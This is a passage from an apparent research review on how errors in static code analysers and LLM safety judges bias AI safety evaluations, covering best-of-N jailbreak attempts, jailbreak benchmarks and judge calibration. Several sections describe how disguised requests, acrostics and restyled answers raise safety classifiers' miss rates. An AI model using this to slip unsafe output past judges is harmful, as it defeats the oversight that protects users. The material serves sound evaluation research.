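| Attempts per request | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a judge has a 1% false-positive rate and an attack makes 100 attempts per request, a perfectly safe model appears to be broken on 63% of requests. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and with that many, even a judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate would mark nearly every request as a success.

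A judge's mistakes are not fully independent in practice. If a judge always misreads answers to one request in a hundred and never misreads the rest, the false rate stays at 1% however many attempts there are. The true figure for 100 attempts probably lies between 1% and 63%. Best-of-N also changes the request's wording at random on each attempt, which may produce more varied answers and so more chances for a new mistake.

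False positives can hide much of a real improvement. Suppose a safety method reduces a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from 2% per attempt to zero. Over *N* = 100 attempts, the true attack success rate falls from 87% to zero. With a judge that catches every harmful answer but has a false-positive rate *f* of 1%, the reported rate would fall from 95% to 63%. Such a judge multiplies the true difference by (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is 0.37 here.

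Missed harmful answers can exaggerate an improvement. If the chance of harm falls from 50% per attempt to 10%, an attacker with 50 attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so the overall risk has barely changed. But if the judge catches only 6% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, the reported risk falls from 78% to 26%.

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison between attacks can also mislead if one attack gets more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests, with 392 answers drawn per request, and another succeeded on 31%, with one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each of a set of plain harmful requests 50 times, with no attack except a setting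 that made its answers more random, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best specialised attack in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts, requiring three flags would lower the chance of wrongly marking a safe model as broken from 63% to 8%. But the number of flags required has to grow with the number of attempts, since the same judge would wrongly flag about 100 answers in 10,000 attempts.

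### Which way the error runs

The table assumes that *J* is positive and that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. The row on the mix of flaws also assumes that the oracle's error rates for each type of flaw and for safe outputs stay the same.

| Situation | Reported gain in points | Reported relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | Understated, by a factor of *J* | Understated, or correct if there are no false alarms |
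| Lower sensitivity for the new system | Overstated if nothing improved; otherwise undetermined | Overstated if there are no false alarms or nothing improved; otherwise undetermined |
| Shifted mix of flaws | Never overstated if no flaw became more common; otherwise undetermined | Undetermined: removing mainly visible flaws tends to overstate it, and removing mainly hidden ones understates it |
| Many attempts, the same number for both systems | Understated if the oracle raises false alarms but misses nothing; otherwise undetermined | Understated if the oracle raises false alarms but misses nothing; otherwise undetermined |

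## How the error rates of static analysers are measured

To measure *s* and *f*, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. NIST, the US standards agency, runs exercises called SATE in which toolmakers try their analysers on shared test code. According to *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, the organisers of the fifth round wanted code that was realistic, plentiful enough for statistics, and supplied with a list of its flaws. They settled for test sets that each met two of the three criteria. What a test set lacks determines which error rates it can provide:

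| Test code | What it lacks | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws with safe counterparts | Realism | *s* and *f* |
| Real projects with known vulnerabilities | A list of code known to be safe | *s* only |
| Real projects where experts review the alerts | A list of the flaws that raised no alert | Precision only |
| Vulnerable code and its patched version | Ordinary safe code | *s* and *f*, on hard pairs |

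### Planted flaws

The OWASP Benchmark is a Java web application built for testing security tools. Version 1.2 has 2,740 test cases, each a small program with one flaw that is either real or only apparent. In an example from OWASP's documentation, the program puts the value of a cookie called "foo" into a directory query without checking it, so visitors can change the query by editing the cookie. Many of the safe cases also read a visitor's data, but replace it with a fixed value before it reaches the dangerous operation. A spreadsheet lists each case's type of flaw, its CWE number and whether the flaw is real.

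A script scores an analyser by checking whether the analyser reported the expected type of flaw in each case's file. The script does not check which line the analyser flagged, and it ignores alerts of any other type. Each case therefore counts as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct pass, which is enough to calculate *s* and *f*.

The benchmark's score is the true-positive rate (*s*) minus the false-positive rate (*f*), so an analyser with an *s* of 98% and an *f* of 5% scores 93 out of 100. This score is Youden's *J*, so an analyser that scores 33 would show about a third of any real improvement in percentage points, if its error rates on the code of both models being compared were the same as on the benchmark.

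A white paper by ShiftLeft, which sold an analyser, compares ten tools. SonarQube had an *s* of 50% and an *f* of 17%, while an unnamed commercial tool had 85% and 52%, so both scored 33. The two would report very different rates of vulnerable code, as CodeQL and Semgrep did in Firouzi and Ghafari's check.

The overall score gives 11 types of flaw equal weight, even though SQL injection has 504 cases and XPath injection, a similar attack on XML files, has 35. A false alarm on a safe XPath case lowers the score almost 12 times as much as one on a safe SQL case. ShiftLeft's own analyser scored 75 with equal weighting and 78 with all the cases pooled. Its false-positive rate was zero for weak cryptography but 49% for path traversal, so neither average would suit an evaluation in which most of the code handles files.

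All 290 of ShiftLeft's false alarms came from three snippets of code that the benchmark reuses. One of them stores a visitor's text and a fixed text in the same collection, then retrieves the fixed one. With 1,325 safe cases, the standard margin of error on *f* is about two percentage points, but handling those three snippets correctly would have cut *f* from 22% to zero. ShiftLeft chose not to handle them because doing so would have required too much computation for its actual product, and tuning for the test alone would have been "intellectually dishonest".

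NIST publishes a larger collection called Juliet. *On the combination of static analysis for software security assessment* (2021) counts 64,099 test cases in C and C++ and 28,881 in Java. A typical Java case has one method that prints the full details of an error, which might reveal secrets, and another that prints only a general message.

The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software (CAS) designed test cases of this kind, with one flawed construct and one or more safe versions. CAS also pointed out a weakness in the usual metrics. A tool that flags every use of a risky function finds all the flaws (100% recall), and if each flaw has one safe version, half of its alerts are correct (50% precision). Its F-score is then 0.67, even though it can't tell flawed code from safe code.

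CAS therefore also measures how often a tool flags the flaw without flagging any of the safe versions, which it calls the discrimination rate. The search tool scores zero. If each flaw has exactly one safe version,

*J* = *D* − *R*

where *D* is the discrimination rate and *R* is the share of pairs that the tool gets backwards, flagging only the safe version. Pairs in which it flags both versions or neither cancel out.

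### Known vulnerabilities and reviewed alerts

In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six analysers for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. They collected 320 real vulnerabilities from public advisories and ran the tools on the affected projects. Every tool missed more than 90% of the vulnerabilities.

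This design can't measure *f*, because an alert elsewhere in the same project may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody has reported. The estimate of *s* may also be too low. If developers had already run an analyser and fixed what it found, the flaws that reached the advisories would mainly be the ones it misses.

Many of the misses had little to do with the quality of the analysis. One tool, MirChecker, crashed on 301 of the 320 projects. Semgrep never crashed, but 309 projects had a type of vulnerability that its rules do not cover. In an AI evaluation, a crashed analyser raises no alerts, so a script that does not check for crashes would count the program as secure.

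To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran the tools on 25 popular projects, and two researchers judged each alert. The paper reports an average false-positive rate of 80.3%. This is the share of alerts that were wrong (one minus precision), not the share of safe code that the tools flagged. The published counts give a lower rate of 78% (1,091 of 1,401 alerts), or 68% if each tool has equal weight.

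Mistaking the 80% for *f* and combining it with an *s* below 10% would give a *J* of about −0.7, which would wrongly suggest that these tools flag safe code far more often than vulnerable code. Calculating the real *f* requires the number of safe places that raised no alert, which the study does not include. Counting them would first require defining a "place" as a line, a function or a whole file.

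Precision varies widely between studies. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), the least precise static analyser had a precision of 94%, but the highest precision in an earlier study of a different application was 26%. An analyser with high precision may still be of little use for security. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021), which covers general code quality, found the highest precision (86%) in Checkstyle, whose warnings are mostly about documentation.

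### High precision in one study, low in another

The Rust results seem to contradict *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, in which Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024) ran eight analysers on the Java part of Juliet. Four had a median precision of 100%, and five had a median recall below 50%. Esposito and colleagues concluded that the high false-positive rate of static analysers is a myth and that missed flaws are the bigger problem.

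Both studies can be right, because precision depends on how common flaws are. In Juliet, an average of 34% of the test cases for each CWE are flawed. Suppose an analyser has an *s* of 50% and an *f* of 1%. Among 1,000 Juliet cases, it would flag 170 of the 340 flawed ones and about 7 of the 660 safe ones, for a precision of 96%. In a real project where 50 of 10,000 functions are flawed, the same analyser would raise 25 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 20%, which is close to the 22% in the Rust study.

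The two studies also count false alarms differently. Esposito and colleagues count an alert on a safe method as a false alarm only if it names the CWE that the method was written to test. The reviewers in the Rust study judged every alert. The medians for Juliet leave out any CWE that a tool never detected, which raises the reported recall. According to its documentation, one tool covers 58 CWEs, but it detected only 9. Together, the eight tools detected 38 of the 112 CWEs in Juliet.

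The remaining difference may come from the tools, since four of the six Rust analysers are academic projects. But in all the studies, the tools missed many flaws. Even on the CWEs that the Java tools could detect, their average recall, weighted by the number of test cases, ranged from 12% to 58%.

### Vulnerable and patched versions

When developers fix a vulnerability, the code before the fix is flawed and the code after it is presumably safe. Running an analyser on both versions gives *s* and *f*. These pairs are a hard test because the two versions may differ by only a line or two.

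*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) includes a static analyser's results on pairs of this kind. For CWE-476, the use of a null pointer, every alert was correct but the tool found only 1.4% of the flaws. For command injection, it had a recall of 6.3% and a precision of 40%. If half of the samples were vulnerable, this implies an *f* of about 9% and a *J* of −0.03. For two other CWEs, the tool detected no flaws but still had an accuracy of 50%, because it was right about every patched version.

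The *f* from patched pairs is probably too high for ordinary safe code, most of which doesn't resemble vulnerable code. But it may be the right figure for judging a safety method that makes small repairs, since the analyser then needs to detect those repairs.

Feiglin and Dar (2026) also object in *SASTBENCH* that a patch may leave part of the flaw in place or add a new one, and that visible signs of a fix can give away the answer. Their benchmark therefore takes its safe examples from Semgrep's alerts. It combines 299 publicly reported vulnerabilities with 2,438 alerts from the same projects that they assume are false, having removed any alert that shares a CWE or a function with a known vulnerability.

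SastBench tests AI agents that sort real alerts from false ones, not the analysers that raise them. Its *f* therefore applies only to code that Semgrep has already flagged. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 58% of the vulnerabilities. Its published precision implies that it also wrongly accepted 35% of the alerts assumed to be false. Some of those alerts may be real flaws, in which case the true *f* would be lower.

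Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of programs that need no labels. They rewrote Rust programs in ways that should not change what they do, for instance by wrapping a function's body in another function. If an analyser gives different results for the two versions, at least one result is wrong. This happened for 2,922 of 88,453 rewritten programs, and in 2,586 of these the rewrite led the analyser to miss a flaw. The method can't provide *s* or *f* because it does not detect mistakes that an analyser makes on both versions.

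### What counts as a match

In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python projects that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable, mainly for teaching. They labelled by hand 676 flaws and 120 "traps", which are safe pieces of code that look dangerous. In one trap, a login function passes the user's input to a database library that makes it harmless.

An alert counts as correct in RealVuln if it names the right file, gives an acceptable CWE and points to within ten lines of the flaw. Each labelled flaw can match only one alert, and every unmatched alert is a false alarm. The same alert can therefore count differently in different benchmarks:

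| Alert | OWASP Benchmark | Juliet, in Esposito and colleagues | RealVuln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type, but 15 lines from the flaw | Hit | Hit, if in the same method | Miss and false alarm |
| Wrong type, at the flaw | Miss | Miss | Miss and false alarm |
| Second correct alert for one flaw | No effect | No effect | False alarm |

RealVuln's rule makes it hard to estimate *f* from its false alarms. Semgrep raised about 460 false alarms, calculated from its published precision (20.5%) and recall (17.5%). At most 120 of these can be traps, so at least 340 were elsewhere in the code, where nobody had listed the safe places. A usable *f* would be the share of traps that each scanner flagged, but the main results table gives only precision, recall and scores based on them.

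Error rates from a benchmark also apply only to evaluations that use the same matching rule. Bruni and colleagues counted only alerts for the flaw that each task targeted, as the OWASP Benchmark does. A paper that counts any alert will have a higher *f*, and its *s* may be higher too, because an unrelated alert can make a vulnerable program count as detected.

### Which score ranks the tools

Pellew and Raza sell one of the 15 scanners, Kolega.Dev, and disclose this in the paper. They rank scanners by a version of the F-score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

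*F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, F2 gives recall four times the weight of precision, and F3 gives it nine times the weight. The choice decides which scanner comes first:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% | 52.4 | 66.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% | 60.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 |
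| Snyk Code | 28% | 17% | 21.0 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Semgrep | 21% | 18% | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Pellew and Raza use F3 because a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. This is a reasonable argument for a company choosing a scanner, but an evaluation needs a tool that preserves differences between models, and F3 does not measure whether a tool does this. Kolega.Dev, a specialised security scanner, ranks sixth by F1, behind five general language models, and the other specialised scanner is near the bottom by all three scores. These rankings contradict the paper's claim that specialised scanners come ahead of general models under every metric.

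Feiglin and Dar rank agents mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the table. It is related to *J* by

MCC = *J* √[*θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))]

where *θ* is the share of cases that are real flaws and *p* is the share that the tool flags. The best agent had an MCC of 0.148 and, by the calculation above, a *J* of 0.23. Only 11% of the cases in SastBench are real vulnerabilities. With the same *s* and *f* but equal numbers of real and false cases, its MCC would rise to 0.23, while *J* would not change. MCC scores from benchmarks with different shares of flawed code are therefore not comparable.

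Feiglin and Dar also report a column labelled F2, but its values match F0.5, which favours precision over recall. On the actual F2 score, which favours recall, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 would beat the best Gemini agent, 0.394 to 0.391.

### Synthetic code against real code

Critics say planted test cases are too easy. Pellew and Raza argue that short, self-contained programs let pattern-matching tools do well without following data across files. SonarQube found 6.5% of the flaws in RealVuln, compared with 50% in ShiftLeft's table for the OWASP Benchmark. The versions and programming languages also differ, so the type of code is only one possible reason for the gap.

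Planted cases are not always easier for analysers, though. *An Empirical Study of Rule-Based and Learning-Based Approaches* (2021) compared three analysers on four datasets and unexpectedly found their lowest recall and MCC on Juliet. In the sixth SATE exercise, NIST (2023) used both known bugs from real programs and bugs that people or software had inserted. The tools' effectiveness varied widely with the test program, the type of bug and its complexity. A fixed adjustment is therefore unlikely to convert a rate measured on planted code into a rate for real code.

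### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Even the labels on planted flaws can be wrong. According to a NIST report quoted in a vendor's press release on PresseBox, alarms from the analyser Astrée helped to "find and fix thousands of mistakes" in Juliet's list of known bugs. An unlisted bug makes a correct alert look like a false alarm, as does a flaw that an exploit misses. Datasets that researchers extract automatically from software projects also contain wrong labels. Pellew and Raza cite a study that found them on more than 40% of the entries in existing collections.

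Other labels are open to dispute. *Takeaways from building a SAST product* describes how SonarSource used the OWASP Benchmark to develop its analyser. On 1,572 cases of injection and similar flaws, the tool flagged 74% of the vulnerable cases and 30% of the safe ones, for a score of 44. Many of the false alarms were about vulnerable code behind a condition that is never true. The benchmark labels such code safe because it never runs, but SonarSource believes developers should fix it anyway. The company also objected that most of the path traversal cases treat creating a file object as dangerous, even if the program never reads or writes the file.

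SonarSource discarded 372 disputed cases and reported an *s* of 85% and an *f* of 1% on the rest, for a score of 84. Discarding those cases could account for the whole increase, though the analyser may also have improved. Neither score is correct for every evaluation. If an evaluation counts only flaws that an attacker could exploit, warnings about unreachable code are false alarms, and the lower score is more accurate on that point.

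Scores also depend on the analyser's settings and the scoring script. OWASP documents how users of the analyser Checkmarx can edit one of its rules to ignore unreachable code, which raises its score. In 2023, a user commented under SonarSource's post that the official scoring script picked up only about 200 of SonarQube's results and gave it a score of roughly 0 to 3. After the user repaired the script, the score was 46. In the repaired script's results, SonarQube still flagged every SQL injection case, including the safe ones, so *J* for that type of flaw was zero.

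OWASP publishes the expected answers with every version, so toolmakers can adjust their products until they pass. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* reports a perfect score for the company's own scanner, with an *s* of 100% and an *f* of zero. The company also tested 36 scanners on a large web application. According to Pellew and Raza, the best fully automated one found 22.7% of the known vulnerabilities.

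### What AI safety evaluations could adopt

The most useful practice to borrow is testing the oracle on pairs with known answers before it scores any model. For code, CWEval's 119 pairs of reference solutions could already serve this purpose. If an analyser had an *s* of 34% and an *f* of 11% on these pairs, *J* would be 0.23, with a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction. That is precise enough to show that *J* is above zero, but not to distinguish it from 0.30. Researchers could test an LLM judge in the same way, using answers in which they have planted a fault.

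The safe half of each pair should include cases that look unsafe, like RealVuln's traps, because using only obviously harmless programs would make *f* look close to zero. For chatbots, the traps might include refusals that repeat the harmful request, and answers that explain how to recognise a scam without helping anyone to run one.

Evaluations should also report *s* and *f* for each type of flaw or harm, because a safety method can change how common each type is. These estimates are imprecise for small categories. The OWASP Benchmark has only 15 vulnerable XPath cases, so an analyser that catches all 15 might still have a true sensitivity as low as 78%, even if the cases were independent. If a category is too small for a useful estimate, researchers can publish the counts so that others can pool them.

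OWASP asks anyone who publishes a score to give the tool's version number, its settings, any changes to its rules and the steps needed to repeat the test. Researchers who publish an AI evaluation could give the same details, along with their matching rule and how they counted outputs that crashed the tool. For an LLM judge, the equivalent details are the exact model, the full instructions and the score at which an answer counts as harmful.

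## Whether error rates measured on a benchmark hold for a model's output

If an analyser's error rates were fixed, researchers could measure them once, on code with known flaws, and use them to correct every later score. Solving *p* = *f* + *Jθ* for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / *J*

This works only if the analyser errs as often on model-written code as it did on the benchmark code. *A.S.E 2.0* tests this directly by running the same queries on both.

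### The same queries on known and generated code

The paper's benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers took the project as it stood just before developers fixed the flaw and cut out the lines that the fix changed (typically about ten). A model has to write the missing lines from a description that does not mention security. In one task, the missing code reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The exploit is a GIF with a width of zero, which makes the program divide by zero if the code doesn't check for it.

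In all 145 tasks, the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the developers' patched version. The researchers compared 13 methods of choosing which project code to show the model, plus six control conditions. Six models wrote 49,590 programs, of which 28,984 passed the functional tests.

The static analysis used CodeQL and Joern, another tool that traces paths through code. The researchers picked queries for each task's type of flaw and counted only alerts whose path crossed the rewritten lines, so unrelated warnings could not affect the result. The error rates were:

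| Code | *s* | *f* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable and patched versions | 83% | 13% | 0.70 |
| Working programs written by models | 60% | 27% | 0.33 |

The margin of error on the first *J* is about 0.08, so chance does not explain the gap.

The exploits broke 76% of the working programs, and the queries flagged 52%. Correcting the 52% with the error rates from the known versions gives (0.52 − 0.13) / 0.70, or 56%, which is 20 points too low. The correction also underestimates differences between methods. If a method made ten points fewer programs exploitable and the queries' error rates stayed the same, the share they flagged would fall by 3.3 points. Dividing by 0.70 would give 4.7 points, less than half of the real improvement.

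Part of the drop in *J* may come from vulnerable programs that withstood the original exploit but not the variants described earlier (7.3% of the survivors on 40 tasks). If that share held for every task and the queries had flagged all of these programs, *J* would rise to 0.40. Even if every alert on a surviving program were correct, *J* would be only 0.63, because the queries missed 8,778 programs that the exploits broke.

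The two oracles also ordered about a fifth of the pairs of methods differently (a Kendall correlation of 0.56). Some of these differences matter little, since eight of the methods had secure pass rates within two points of each other under the exploits. But static analysis favoured ProCC-Multi, which produced working but exploitable code more often than any other method (in 50% of its programs).

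### Different flaws in the same tasks

The published counts show that the extra misses can't be fully explained by a few difficult tasks supplying most of the exploitable programs. The queries missed the original flaw in about 25 tasks. Each task has 342 generated programs, so those 25 tasks could account for at most 8,550 of the 8,778 misses. If they had an average number of exploitable programs, they would account for only about 3,800, so more than half of the misses probably came from tasks where the same queries had caught the original flaw.

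This suggests that models often write flaws that are harder to detect than the ones developers left in the same place. The paper's example of a missed flaw is an off-by-one error, where the code checks a length but allows one element too many. An analyser that looks for a missing check could pass this code.

A task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, shows other ways a check can fail. In the original code, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. Some of the generated versions checked only that the user was logged in, so they did not stop the attacker, who was logged in. Four others checked the right permission, but only after processing the request.

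Methods that show the model more of a project's security code can lead it to write more programs that call a safeguard but are still exploitable. The rate of such programs rose from 4.0 per 100 with ordinary methods to 9.4 with security-aware ones. Error rates measured on the output of one method may therefore not hold for another, even with the same models and tasks.

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared C++ code written by people and by models for 851 programming-competition problems. Sanitizers, which report memory errors and other invalid operations while a program runs, flagged 9.3% of the compiled programs from three open-weight models and 2.6% of those by people. The static analyser clang-tidy flagged 30% of the models' programs and 59% of the human ones. If clang-tidy had the same error rates on both groups and flagged flawed programs more often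 than sound ones (a positive *J*), it should have flagged a larger share of the models' programs, unless the sanitizers missed many flaws in the human code.

Integer overflows were about eight times as common in the models' code as in human-written code, and one kind of memory overflow was about ten times as common, while people more often wrote code that read outside an array. The models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5) are old, so these ratios may not apply to current models.

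Even a harmless coding habit can change how often an analyser fails. Mahmud and colleagues also used ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that would make a program fail. At first it could not read 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of Gemma's. The main cause was a line that loads all the standard C++ libraries, which appeared in 84% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. After three small edits that did not change what the programs do, the failure rate on human code fell to 21.5%.

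### From planted flaws to real projects

Error rates can also change between two benchmarks of known flaws. *PyFlow* (2026) reports results for existing Python analysers on two datasets from *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing SAST Tools for Python* (2026). One has 120 programs with a planted flaw and 120 fixed versions. The other has 108 known vulnerabilities from real projects, with patched versions for 98. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

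| Analyser | *s*, planted | *f*, planted | *J*, planted | *s*, real | *f*, real | *J*, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 71% | 7% | 0.64 | 12% | 3% | 0.09 |
| Semgrep | 66% | 13% | 0.53 | 41% | 23% | 0.17 |
| Bearer | 59% | 23% | 0.37 | 35% | 23% | 0.12 |
| CodeQL | 41% | 8% | 0.33 | 32% | 13% | 0.18 |

Of the four analysers, Snyk ranks first on planted flaws and last on real ones. Between planted and real flaws, *J* falls by almost half for CodeQL and by more than four-fifths for Snyk.

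Using model-written code does not make a benchmark representative. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the planted programs, but the researchers asked for each to be built around one known flaw. In an evaluation, a model makes mistakes while working on some other task.

Analysers for C also do well on synthetic bugs but worse on real projects, where *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* found that they missed 47% to 80% of the vulnerabilities.

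### A false-positive rate higher than the score

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had the same problem with LLM judges. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both as written and disguised with jailbreak techniques. The judges rated 11.08% of the answers to the plain requests unsafe, and 18.65% of those to the disguised ones. This difference of 7.57 percentage points is the benchmark's "Resilience Gap".

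Several language models produce the verdicts in stages. They check whether the answer is a refusal, decode it if necessary, and then score how far it treats the harm as acceptable and how much practical help it gives. In most categories, the top score on either scale results in a verdict of unsafe.

Against human labels, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The paper defines the second figure as a share of safe answers, so it is *f*, not the share of flags that were wrong. A judge with these error rates would flag 37.9% of answers on average even if a model never gave an unsafe one. Correcting the benchmark's two scores with these error rates gives true rates of −59% and −42%, which are impossible.

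The judges must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in calibration. As long as they flag unsafe answers at least as often as safe ones, the false-alarm rate *f* cannot exceed the share of answers flagged, apart from sampling error. So *f* is at most about 11% for plain requests and 19% for disguised ones. For plain requests about violent crime, the judges flagged 3 of 192 answers, or 1.6%.

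The difference probably comes from how Maple and colleagues built the calibration sample. It has 859 answers, all to attacks, drawn from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. One attempt at each combination would give 1,800 answers, and the paper does not explain how the team chose the 859. The team also used the sample to refine the attacks, so the sample may contain unusually few plain refusals.

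The proportion of refusals affects *f* because refusals are easy to grade. Suppose the judges never flag a refusal but flag half of the safe answers that engage with the request. If three-quarters of the safe answers in the calibration sample engage, *f* is about 38% there. If only one in ten engages in the benchmark, *f* is 5% there. The judges are equally good in both cases, and *f* differs only because the proportion of safe answers that engage is different.

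Other differences may have contributed. The researchers dropped one of their 12 attacks from the results because the judges could not handle it properly, but its false alarms may still be in the 37.9% if it was among the ten used for calibration. The human labels are also uncertain, because a single person labelled all but the first 40 answers. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88).

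### Does relative grading cancel the error?

Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the unsafe rates as precise. They argue that the judges are still stable enough for relative grades, which are based on the ratio of each model's unsafe rate to a reference model's. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a "Good", a ratio from 1.5 to 3 a "Fair", and anything higher a "Poor". Using a ratio is meant to offset errors common to all the models.

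As with relative reductions, division can cancel missed answers but not false alarms. The table shows the effect for a model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time and a reference model that does so 5% of the time, with *s* at 83.6%:

| False-positive rate, the same for both models | Measured ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | Poor |
| 10% | 1.8 | Fair |
| 37.9% | 1.2 | Good |

With the error rates from calibration, the highest possible ratio would be 83.6 / 37.9, or 2.2, so no model could be rated "Poor", however unsafe it was.

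The Resilience Gap is the difference between results with and without an attack, so false alarms cancel if they are equally common in both. The paper gives a reason to doubt that they are, since it describes answers to attacks as much harder to grade. If 10% of answers were unsafe in both conditions and *s* stayed at 83.6%, a rise in the false alarm rate *f* from 3% to 11.4% would produce the whole gap of 7.57 points.

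The attacks probably had some real effect. The average gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. If nothing else had changed, *f* would have had to rise by at least that much to produce it. But the calibration sample shows that the judges can wrongly flag 37.9% of safe answers, so even this gap does not prove that the models became less safe. Labelling random samples of the benchmark's own answers, with separate samples for plain and disguised requests, would be a better check.

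Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' errors may vary with the model, the attack and the format of the answer. They withheld each model's results by type of harm because they could not yet give margins of error that account for these mistakes. They plan a larger set of human labels for the next version.

### Style, disguise and borderline answers

Restyling an answer can change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. Rewriting harmful answers as stories raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 24 percentage points and WildGuard's by 12. Bullet points slightly improved all the judges' accuracy. A new model that writes in a different style from the one used for calibration could therefore change *s* without being any safer.

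Error rates also depend on how a request is disguised. Yang and colleagues found that when a request was split into pieces for the model to join, the typical classifier wrongly flagged 42% of safe answers. When the request was hidden in an acrostic, all seven classifiers missed more of the unsafe answers. The effect of a disguise also varied with the type of harm, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly found that the effect of an attack varied with the model.

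Changes in the number of borderline answers are harder to separate from changes in safety. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical chatbots from sounding more certain than the evidence allows. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt reduced the unsafe rate by 24.7 points according to GPT-5.4-nano but by 13.1 points according to Claude Sonnet 5.

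GPT-5.4-nano judged answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash unsafe at a rate 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet did, but the gap was only 5 points for answers from Grok 4.3. The paper concludes that GPT-5.4-nano flags too many answers and that the excess depends on which model wrote them. The larger gap could also arise because Gemini gave more borderline answers, on which the two judges apply different standards. In either case, a correction based on Grok's answers would not be accurate for Gemini's.

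### Planting faults to test LLM judges

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges on planted faults, much as benchmarks test static analysers. The judges graded AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks and made 416 copies, each with one fault, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models then judged every run separately.

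The main measure is *paired discrimination* (Youden's *J* calculated on pairs), the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. The two best judges scored 0.81, and the average was 0.75. A separate set of 60 harmless edits, such as changing the order of fields, made little difference, so the judges were not just reacting to signs of editing.

The scores depended heavily on what the judges could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and had a *J* of about zero, even though the underlying models were the same. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and evidence. Someone who calibrates a judge on full records can't use the resulting error rate for an evaluation that shows the judge only final answers.

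Performance also varied with the type of fault. *J* was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but 0.45 when the agent misreported a value from the records. In some of these cases, the judge identified the contradiction but still labelled the run safe.

Ghafouri also calculates the best judge's precision when faults are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of its warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% did. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a false-positive rate of about 2.6%, or five of the 193 correct runs wrongly flagged. Because that rate is based on only five false positives, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 6%. Between 13% and 50% of warnings would then be correct when 1% of runs contain a fault.

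The planted faults may not match those agents make on their own. Ghafouri chose how many of each type to include and wrote 56 of the 193 correct runs from reference solutions, including 32 of the 34 that ordered medication. The dosing results are therefore weak evidence of how well judges spot dosing mistakes in an agent's own runs.

### Reweighting and recalibrating

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction for a judge's errors remains valid when the calibration sample and the test set contain different shares of correct answers, as long as the errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. They usually depend on other things as well.

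If the mix of fault types has changed, researchers can reweight the error rates by measuring sensitivity separately for each type and averaging the results according to how common each type is among the new unsafe outputs. In Ghafouri's study, the judges caught 84% of the faults on average. Misreported values made up 60 of the 416 faults, and the judges caught 49% of those. If misreported values made up half of the faults in real use, with the others in the same proportions, the average would fall to 70%.

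Medical researchers use a similar method when they apply error rates from one group of people to another. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) found that the correction was less biased when it gave more weight to the people who most resembled the participants in a new trial.

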